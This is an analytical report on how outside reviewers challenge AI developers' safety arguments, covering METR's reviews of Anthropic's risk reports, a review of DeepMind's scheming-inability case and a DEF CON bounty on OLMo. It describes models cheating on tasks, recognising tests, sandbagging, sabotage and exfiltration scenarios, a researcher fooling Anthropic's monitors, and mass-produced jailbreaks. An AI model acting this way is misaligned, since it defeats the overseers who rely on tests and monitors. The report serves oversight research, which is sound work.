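0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This exceeds the 70% from debate once p is above about 0.7, so a judge who hears only a usually truthful applicant could make more correct decisions overall than one who hears both sides. But that judge would still accept about 63% of the false claims, and wrongly approving a dangerous system may do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one.

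A larger study gave similar results for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 participants about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. The debate group started about ten points lower, so some of its gain may be drift towards the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers asked about a related point the debaters had not discussed, accuracy was 58.4%, not reliably better than guessing.

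In the same study, combining people's separate votes after a debate, with more weight for confident voters, gave 65.3% accuracy. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. A panel could record each member's view before they confer, with almost no extra effort.

When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger models probably knew many of the answers already. They also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit only when the debaters could assess answers better than the judge.

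These experiments had known answers and lasted minutes, and both debaters were equally capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that simple debate assumes both sides will argue in earnest. If a challenger at a safety hearing lacks documents or experts, the judge is closer to hearing from a single adviser.

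## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had documents and expertise that most challengers lack. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it reviewed three arguments by Anthropic that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's staff read unpublished material, questioned Anthropic's staff in writing and published their objections. There was no hearing, and Anthropic did not need METR's approval to proceed.

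| Anthropic's argument | Models | Date of METR's review | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage, summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Report on sabotage, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Section on automated research, Risk Report of February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 8 May 2026 | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

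Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model using its access to an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, on its own initiative, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research or leave a hidden weakness in code for a later model to exploit. Automated research is dangerous for a different reason, which is that models that do research very quickly could upset the balance of power between countries or speed up AI development itself.

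### Grading the claims

Anthropic (2025) described the pilot report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later create. METR developed its method on the pilot and used it again in 2026. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers divided Anthropic's argument into its main claims and graded each on three points:

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up?
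- Analytical rigour: did the reasoning support the claim, and was Anthropic realistic about how strong it was?
- Agreement: did METR believe the claim, on evidence from the report or from anywhere else?

METR also ranked its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the conclusion. A critical issue was severe enough to affect the conclusion, and METR recorded none in any of the three reviews.

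The benefit of separate grades is clearest in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's case had four main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
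| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted that Anthropic's tests had found nothing, but was unsure whether they would have caught a model that was hiding something. A single overall grade would have concealed this doubt, which is probably the most important one in the review, because a clean result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have failed.

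### What the questions turned up

The pilot review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team at METR. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave the team a draft of a parallel internal review and let them talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about tests on an early version of Opus 4.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's monitors check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still having them, which would make the monitors less useful.

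Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Cross-examination is supposed to achieve this, and it may have worked better in writing because Anthropic had time to find out whether its first answer was right. A witness at a hearing who believed that answer would probably have repeated it, as Milton Shaw's failures of memory at the American cooling hearings suggest.

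METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a company's account. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into one model than into another.

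An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the earlier ones. The main remaining disagreement was about what Opus 4 could do without reasoning in text. Anthropic thought a model would need such reasoning to deceive its testers on a complex task. METR thought hiding a goal or recognising a test might be simple enough to do by something like instinct, although it considered this unlikely to create much risk in a model as limited as Opus 4.

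METR asked Anthropic for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and some of the answers reassured METR. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR initially recorded a significant issue because the report explained so little about the scan. Anthropic then described the results and further checks. It also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though staff had looked at these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced the issue to a minor one.

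Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

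### Tests that a model may recognise

METR's main objection to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was that a model may realise it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from invented scenarios, including honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise that these were artificial. It found the results hard to interpret without knowing how often Opus 4.6 recognised this and whether its behaviour then changed.

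In its own tests of how long a software task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, against 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its testing setup and did not look for cheating in the same way both times. On a separate set of long tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour of this kind, and METR thought it might have missed other things, some of them worse.

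METR also disputed the scope of the report's conclusion. Anthropic had stated in the pilot report that its case depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because the model might have more opportunity for sabotage there than at Anthropic. The new report dropped this assumption, although it still treated sabotage at other developers as one of eight routes to a catastrophe. METR wanted the assumption restored. A reviewer who remembered the previous report could raise this objection without seeing any secret documents.

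### Checking the redactions

Anthropic withheld five passages of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report from the public and showed them to METR. The reviewers assessed them by four criteria:

1. What sort of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the reason that Anthropic gave in public?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's?
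4. Did any redaction matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic said four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, though it noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic without improving public understanding much, but that some of the information in one could be published with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

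Outside readers can't judge a redacted passage, so it is useful to have someone who has read it confirm that it contains nothing decisive. However, this check covered only redacted text. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it said in private correspondence, such as the problems with the side-task experiments.

### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four categories of risk. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the lowest of the four ratings. The highest rating, low with substantial uncertainty, was for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review the weapons sections.

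The case on automated research can be set out in four steps:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even with three months of modest improvements to the software around it.
- Therefore it is not close to fully automating AI research.
- AI research is a good early indicator for other fields.
- Therefore the risk that the model will cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field is very low.

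Anthropic could no longer establish the first step by testing, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out this level of ability now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little the survey could establish. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

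| | Under 50% | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic followed up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had given the higher answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

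In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this as a no because the person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it means the person's answer is missing. METR recorded this as a significant issue and suggested an accurate summary: fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

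The missing answer would probably not have changed anyone's mind about the model. The wording of the lowest answer is a much bigger problem, because "unlikely" covered any chance from 0 to 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same summary. A larger sample would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

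The follow-up could also have biased the result. Some staff may have misunderstood the question and overstated or understated the risk. Anthropic went back only to those whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct their mistakes but not those of anyone who had wrongly answered "unlikely". Employees may also feel more pressure in a direct conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

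The survey's wording may also have hinted to staff which answers Anthropic expected. Anthropic told them at the start that their answers would help it rule a higher risk level in or out, and placed the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, as it had found in its own randomised trials with software developers. It especially doubted that staff could estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had not used it for long.

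### Accepting the conclusion without the evidence

METR found significant problems with the later steps too. A model does not have to automate all of AI research to speed it up dangerously. Progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before weapons research or hacking. METR thought that order was probably right, but said it lacked the expertise in those fields to investigate.

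Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and information about how staff used it. These helped, but METR said it still needed the outside evidence. With only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

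METR separated the question of whether the model was dangerous from the question of whether Anthropic had shown that it was not. The challengers at the American cooling hearings had blurred this distinction.

But the outside evidence could not have supported a decision to release Opus 4.6, because much of it came from use after the release. Months of uneventful use are good evidence about the model in use, but they provide little evidence about the next one. There is no comparable evidence for a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

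Whether METR ranks an issue as critical depends partly on whether it believes the report's conclusion for other reasons. METR explained that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have ranked some issues as critical if the answers were not good enough. The review listed no critical issues, even though METR considered the report's main evidence nearly worthless for judging the overall level of risk. A hearing would therefore need a separate finding on whether the developer had proved its case.

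### Nine weeks of correspondence

The review of the automated-research section took nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares an unpublished supplement, and the review begins |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of objections |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of the full review |
| 27 April | METR sends two final versions |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

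METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The original assesses the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version leaves out the miscounted answer and one minor issue, so its summary states that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An appendix lists what METR removed. METR (2026) recommends that people read the original.

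In March, METR (2026) also published two reviews of the sabotage report, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised draft from 3 March. METR was able to drop two significant issues and six minor ones from the second review. Outsiders can compare the two reviews to see what changed in response to the criticism. They can't easily do this for the pilot report, because only the totals from an earlier draft are public.

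The reviews improved Anthropic's reports, but they show no sign that Anthropic delayed or restricted a model as a result. People were already using Opus 4.6 before METR began either of the 2026 reviews. By the time the May review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review applied to.

### The terms METR worked under

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot or May reviews. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and said the change did not affect any major conclusion.

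For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which gave METR some protection because people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

Anthropic never used its veto, but the veto may still have influenced the reviews. A reviewer has a reason to soften objections if the company can suppress the whole document and the reviewer hopes to be invited back. METR said that Anthropic's check did not change the conclusions or tone of the pilot review. It made no such statement about the 2026 reviews, though the May review is fairly critical.

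The public also had no part in the exchange, so nobody but METR could ask follow-up questions. Outsiders saw Anthropic's answers only through METR's summaries, and METR could not publish the completed checklist from the pilot. If Anthropic disagreed with an objection, it could leave its report unchanged, because no inspector or regulator had to rule on the point.

METR does not say in any of the three reviews who paid for the work. This matters because a reviewer that depends on the developer's fees may be careful not to lose them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, only partly addresses this problem. In the version effective from 8 July, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not be teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success. The policy does not state who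 pays for a review, or whether a fee would count as a financial interest. Ontario's funding panels, by contrast, named the payer in each case.

### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and says that it is working towards regular public reviews by outsiders. But Anthropic has to obtain one on its own initiative only if both of these conditions hold:

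- the report covers a "highly capable" model; and
- the public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two years of such growth would be an 81-fold increase, and a model would have to help achieve roughly that in one year. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, describes the standard as "a very high bar".

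The July revision clarified the standard, making a mandatory review less likely. If AI tools make research twice as fast but further improvements become twice as hard to find, models improve at the old rate. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might just continue, and it wants to identify the point at which AI starts to improve itself at a dramatically increasing rate. This is a defensible reading of "acceleration", but it means models could be doing a great deal of the company's research before anyone outside had to check its account of them.

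The condition about redactions has a gap, because a company can publish a report in full and still leave out the fact a reviewer would most want to know. METR's May review shows how this can happen. Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any redactions in the automated-research section, and the miscounted survey answer was missing because Anthropic had never put it in the report. Outsiders could learn from the published system card for Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and tests, that five people had changed their answers, but not that one of them had given no new answer.

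When a review is mandatory, the reviewers get better terms than METR had. Anthropic must show them everything except what it has to withhold for legal reasons, though it may divide the report among several reviewers. They must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or architecture. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, so Anthropic can't have a general veto over what they publish.

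The timing is less favourable, because the outside reviewers are criticising a judgement that executives have already made. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a risk report before it goes to the board. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and that it may later require this.

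### A power the Trust had not used

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic gave it this power on 29 April 2026, two days after METR submitted its final versions. Anthropic must arrange any review the Trust requests, and the Trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

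The Trust's power to order a review may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it does not depend on whether Anthropic thinks a model has crossed a threshold. The Trust could, for instance, order a review of the weapons sections that METR did not review. But it can also keep the result private, and then the public would not learn how good the argument is.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That would leave its models below the threshold for a mandatory review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the Trust had not requested a review of this report either, and thought it should at least request one next time. The August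 report covered models that Anthropic used heavily for its own research, but it came out without the kind of outside review that found the problems in February's report.

### METR's assessments of other companies

METR has also done its own risk assessment, rather than only reviewing a developer's argument. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might set themselves up to operate without the company's control. METR examined whether the agents had the means, a motive and an opportunity to cause harm. This assessment avoids a limitation of the earlier reviews, in which Anthropic chose the claims and most of the evidence.

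The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and see unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled them. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR might disclose. According to METR (2026), the companies had no editorial control over the public report and, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. These terms are better than a company veto over the public report, though the companies still decided which unpublished evidence the public could see.

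Direct testing can also answer questions that a reviewer can only raise in a written review. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic try to defeat its own monitoring, which then covered about 10% of the use of its coding tool. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes such a test, in which a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It judged that the same attack would be very hard for current models, which do much of their planning in text that monitors can read.

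## Challenges made from public information

Few outsiders can read a developer's unpublished evidence or question its staff, as METR did at Anthropic. Most challengers have to work from what the developer publishes or from what the model does when they try it. In April 2026, a team of reviewers used published information to challenge a safety case by Google DeepMind. In August 2024, hundreds of people at a hacking conference tried out a smaller model, and those who showed that its documentation was wrong won cash.

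### DeepMind's argument in seven steps

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both stealth and situational awareness and the model lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also examines the reasons DeepMind gave for each half. With those reasons put back in, the argument runs roughly like this:

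1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company.
2. The model will work under oversight at least as strong.
3. So the model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
5. It did worse than humans on tests of stealth, so it lacks that level of stealth.
6. It failed tests of situational awareness, so it lacks that too.
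7. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

Steps 3 and 5 are enough on their own to reach the conclusion, and so are steps 4 and 6. A critic therefore has to refute a step in both the stealth half and the awareness half, or find one objection that damages both.

Shared weaknesses matter a great deal in an argument with this structure. Suppose each half has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the halves fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But if a shared cause accounts for 5 of each 10 percentage points, that chance rises to about 5%.

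Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop. Reviewers using this method look for defeaters throughout the argument, and a case is complete only when no credible doubt could change its conclusion.

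DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, so it does not show which objections the company accepts.

### What DeepMind left undefined

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, rather than DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues thought that DeepMind still had to state what its own case covered, since nobody can review a claim without knowing what it is about. They set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

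They also asked what DeepMind meant by "the model". A language model normally runs inside other software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions, while monitors and people check what it does. The team wrote its own description of this system, with 11 components, and judged that DeepMind's tests covered one of them, the language model itself.

DeepMind extended the case to the model's immediate successors for four months but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers also wanted a log of hazards, a target for acceptable risk, and an account of who would oversee the model and how.

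DeepMind could answer most of these complaints by adding documentation, and its conclusion might still hold. But some of the answers could change the verdict, because a model that only a few researchers use has far fewer ways to cause a disaster than one that edits code for Android or Google Search.

A more serious complaint is that DeepMind's headline claim is broader than its argument, which covers only scheming. The claim, as stated in DeepMind's diagram, is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers every kind of harm from a model with the wrong aims. According to the reviewers, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

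The reviewers described several routes to severe harm that don't require stealth or situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests a model in a poorly isolated environment, with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model collects credentials, sends them out and establishes itself on a computer the company doesn't control. Less than three months after the review, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Those models were newer and came from a different company, but the incident makes the reviewers' scenario more plausible.

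This objection defeats the headline claim as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could repair the claim by adding "through scheming", but it would then need a separate argument for the other routes.

### Oversight and two expensive accidents

The reviewers grouped their main objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. One counter-case is about human oversight, which steps 1 to 3 depend on.

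DeepMind's diagram gives "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. They offered two counter-examples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers estimated the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began running faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change passed the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

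Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not refute a claim about severe harm as they defined it. The losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceeded the threshold. The article the reviewers cite gives an estimate of "up to £2.3bn" for British losses, which is weaker than "or more", but even half that sum would be over $1 billion.

DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas step 1 is about sabotage. An accident shows how much damage one bad change can do, but not that a saboteur could get such a change past a reviewer. However, a model that did not need to avoid detection afterwards would only have to make its sabotage look like an ordinary mistake until the code ran. That takes some stealth, but probably less than the most skilled humans have. The CrowdStrike incident therefore defeats the claim in DeepMind's diagram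 and leaves step 3 with little support.

The French bank Société Générale, mentioned in an appendix to the review, may be a better example. It lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions, which is closer to scheming than a faulty update is.

Step 2 is also open to challenge because AI models work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. Tired or hurried reviewers may approve whatever they are given. In DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is evidence against its case. DeepMind had admitted that companies might save money by overseeing AI less closely than they oversee staff, but it kept the assumption that they would not.

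The reviewers noticed a related problem but did not have time to develop it. DeepMind called its case an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish this from a control argument, the weaker claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe under existing safeguards. Steps 1 to 3 rely on human oversight, so the stealth half is largely a control argument. If managers relaxed the oversight, that half could fail even with the same model and test scores.

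### What the tests could show

The half of the argument about awareness does not depend on oversight in the same way, so the reviewers also had to undermine step 4 or step 6 to defeat the whole argument.

On step 4, the reviewers argued that a model does not always have to work out its own circumstances, because it may get this information from people or software. Its instructions may describe the company's systems, its stored notes may build up over many sessions, and somebody may give it a password. The doubt is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it with a working model. They also found that the research DeepMind cited did not establish how much awareness a schemer needs.

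The reviewers' objection to step 6 is more concrete. In nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, the model could finish the task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file. The other two each tested a different ability, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon, which would reveal little about its awareness.

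Two of the five stealth tests supported DeepMind's claim reasonably well. In one, the model had to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and in the other it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. The reviewers thought two of the remaining three were weak evidence against the claim. Overall, they found moderate support for the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the conclusion that it lacked these abilities in real use.

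The most damaging objection to the tests is that a model could fail them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine steps 5 and 6 together, and the two-part argument fails if one cause can undermine both. The reasoning is also partly circular, because a model needs some awareness of its situation to know that it should fail, and DeepMind inferred that the model lacked awareness from tests that an aware model could have failed deliberately.

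DeepMind had listed sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. They also had no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged. Their objection removes support for the conclusion without showing that it is false. DeepMind could answer the objection only with a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

The reviewers took their criticism of testing further than necessary. They wrote that engineers usually have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this through testing would take about three billion tests without a failure, by the same calculation as for the 100 practice break-ins described earlier. No AI developer could meet this standard by testing alone, so the objection applies to every safety case that relies on tests, not just DeepMind's.

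The last counter-case is that testing the product is never enough, and that DeepMind should also have given evidence about how the company works. For example, who checks that an updated version is still the one the testers examined? Could the model have helped write the software that tests it? Who can stop managers from weakening oversight to save money? These are sensible questions for a company about to deploy a dangerous model, but they are requests for more evidence and do not show that any of the seven steps is wrong.

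### How much was new

The review lists 20 defeaters in DeepMind's argument and marks ten as already noted by DeepMind, so those ten add little. The new ones include the mismatch between the headline and the argument, the narrowness of the awareness tests, and the possibility that the deployed system supplies what the model lacks. DeepMind also had not explained why the doubts it admitted were acceptable. It called them important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

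When the review team first read DeepMind's paper, before any structured analysis, its members raised many of the doubts that appear in the final review, and the more experienced members noticed more of them. The team then spent much of its time reconstructing things that DeepMind probably knew, such as how the parts of the deployed system fitted together. The reviewers wrote that with a quick way to ask questions, they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing material before going further.

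DeepMind had also publicly released its tests, but the steps listed in the review do not include running them. With more time, a team could have run them with different instructions or tools to see whether the model's scores improved. That would have tested the claim of inability directly, without confidential documents.

### Paying hackers to correct the documentation

Participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, ran their own tests on OLMo, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the perspective of the panel that judged the results.

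The institute wrote a model card, a document that explains what a model is for and how well it performs, and made its claims impossible to live up to on purpose. It claimed that OLMo suited all common uses of a language model, and that a second model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful requests. The organisers then dared the participants to prove the card wrong. The panel judged each report on three points:

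- Significance: is the flaw important?
- Evidence: does the evidence support it?
- Consistency: does the behaviour contradict the documentation?

Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped people from submitting only the failures.

The panel and the participants first disagreed about what counts as a flaw. A language model fails some of the time, so one bad answer may only reflect a known failure rate. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, but the participants were used to looking for security holes, where one successful break-in is enough proof. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review.

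The refusals frustrated one security engineer who kept submitting single prompts. During the first day the panel agreed to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and claim $50 for each. At the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which frustrated the engineer again. He later won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

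Changing the rules halfway through was hard on participants, but the panel had good reason to do it because it had been paying for quantity. McGregor and colleagues still think the small payments were useful, since the engineer would not have persisted without them. But a bounty hunter, unlike Ontario's funded challengers, is paid only after a success and bears the cost of every search that fails.

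### What the hackers found

The clearest correction concerned legal advice. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that a model suited to all common uses should be able to give it, and showed that OLMo readily did so but sometimes invented its answers. The panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice. Other documents from the institute had already excluded it, but the participants had not seen them. The flaw was therefore partly an inconsistency between the institute's documents, which is useful for an outsider to catch.

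McGregor and colleagues claim that the correction makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who have filed court papers citing cases invented by AI. That seems optimistic, because the new wording did not stop OLMo from answering legal questions and can only help people who read model cards.

The event also exposed a fault in the safeguards. The system was supposed to refuse any request that WildGuard flagged as harmful. Instead, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Participants could not see how the two models were connected, so they reported the failures, and the panel, which had inside knowledge, found the cause while working through the reports. DeepMind's reviewers had nobody with inside knowledge to find the causes of the problems they raised.

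The panel consisted of people from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so the developer's side ruled on whether its own documentation was wrong. Volunteers helped participants put their points to the panel but had no vote. The panel's makeup probably did little harm here, because the institute wanted people to find flaws and the largest prize was $1,000. A company about to release a valuable model would have much more to lose by agreeing with a challenger.

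The event worked as well as it did because the model card made definite claims. McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model violates its purpose unless the developer has stated that purpose. They contrast two ways to state it. A developer can claim that a model is good for everything and rule out uses as they turn out to be unsafe, as the card did with legal advice. Or it can list the uses it has shown to be safe and forbid all others, which is closer to a safety case. The second way gives challengers fewer claims to attack but gives users a better idea of what the developer has checked.

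OLMo's developers promised to use the reports in later versions. Other developers have also run bounty schemes, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, cites ODIN's programme for generative AI and Anthropic's for model safety. Anthropic expanded its programme in the same month as the DEF CON event. Such schemes normally reward people for making a model misbehave, so they might not reward a critic who showed, as DeepMind's reviewers did, that a developer's conclusion did not follow from its test results.

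McGregor and colleagues wanted a public database of AI flaws, like the American one for security vulnerabilities, and legal protection for independent testers. Both would help challengers who work without the developer's cooperation. A challenger who found one bad answer could also search the database for other reports of the same failure, which would be evidence of a pattern.

### Arguing that a system is dangerous

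Clymer and colleagues recommend a risk case, which is an argument that a system is too dangerous to use. They describe reading it beside the safety case as "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". A counter-case does not have to prove that the system is too dangerous, and a collection of flaws is not enough to do so.

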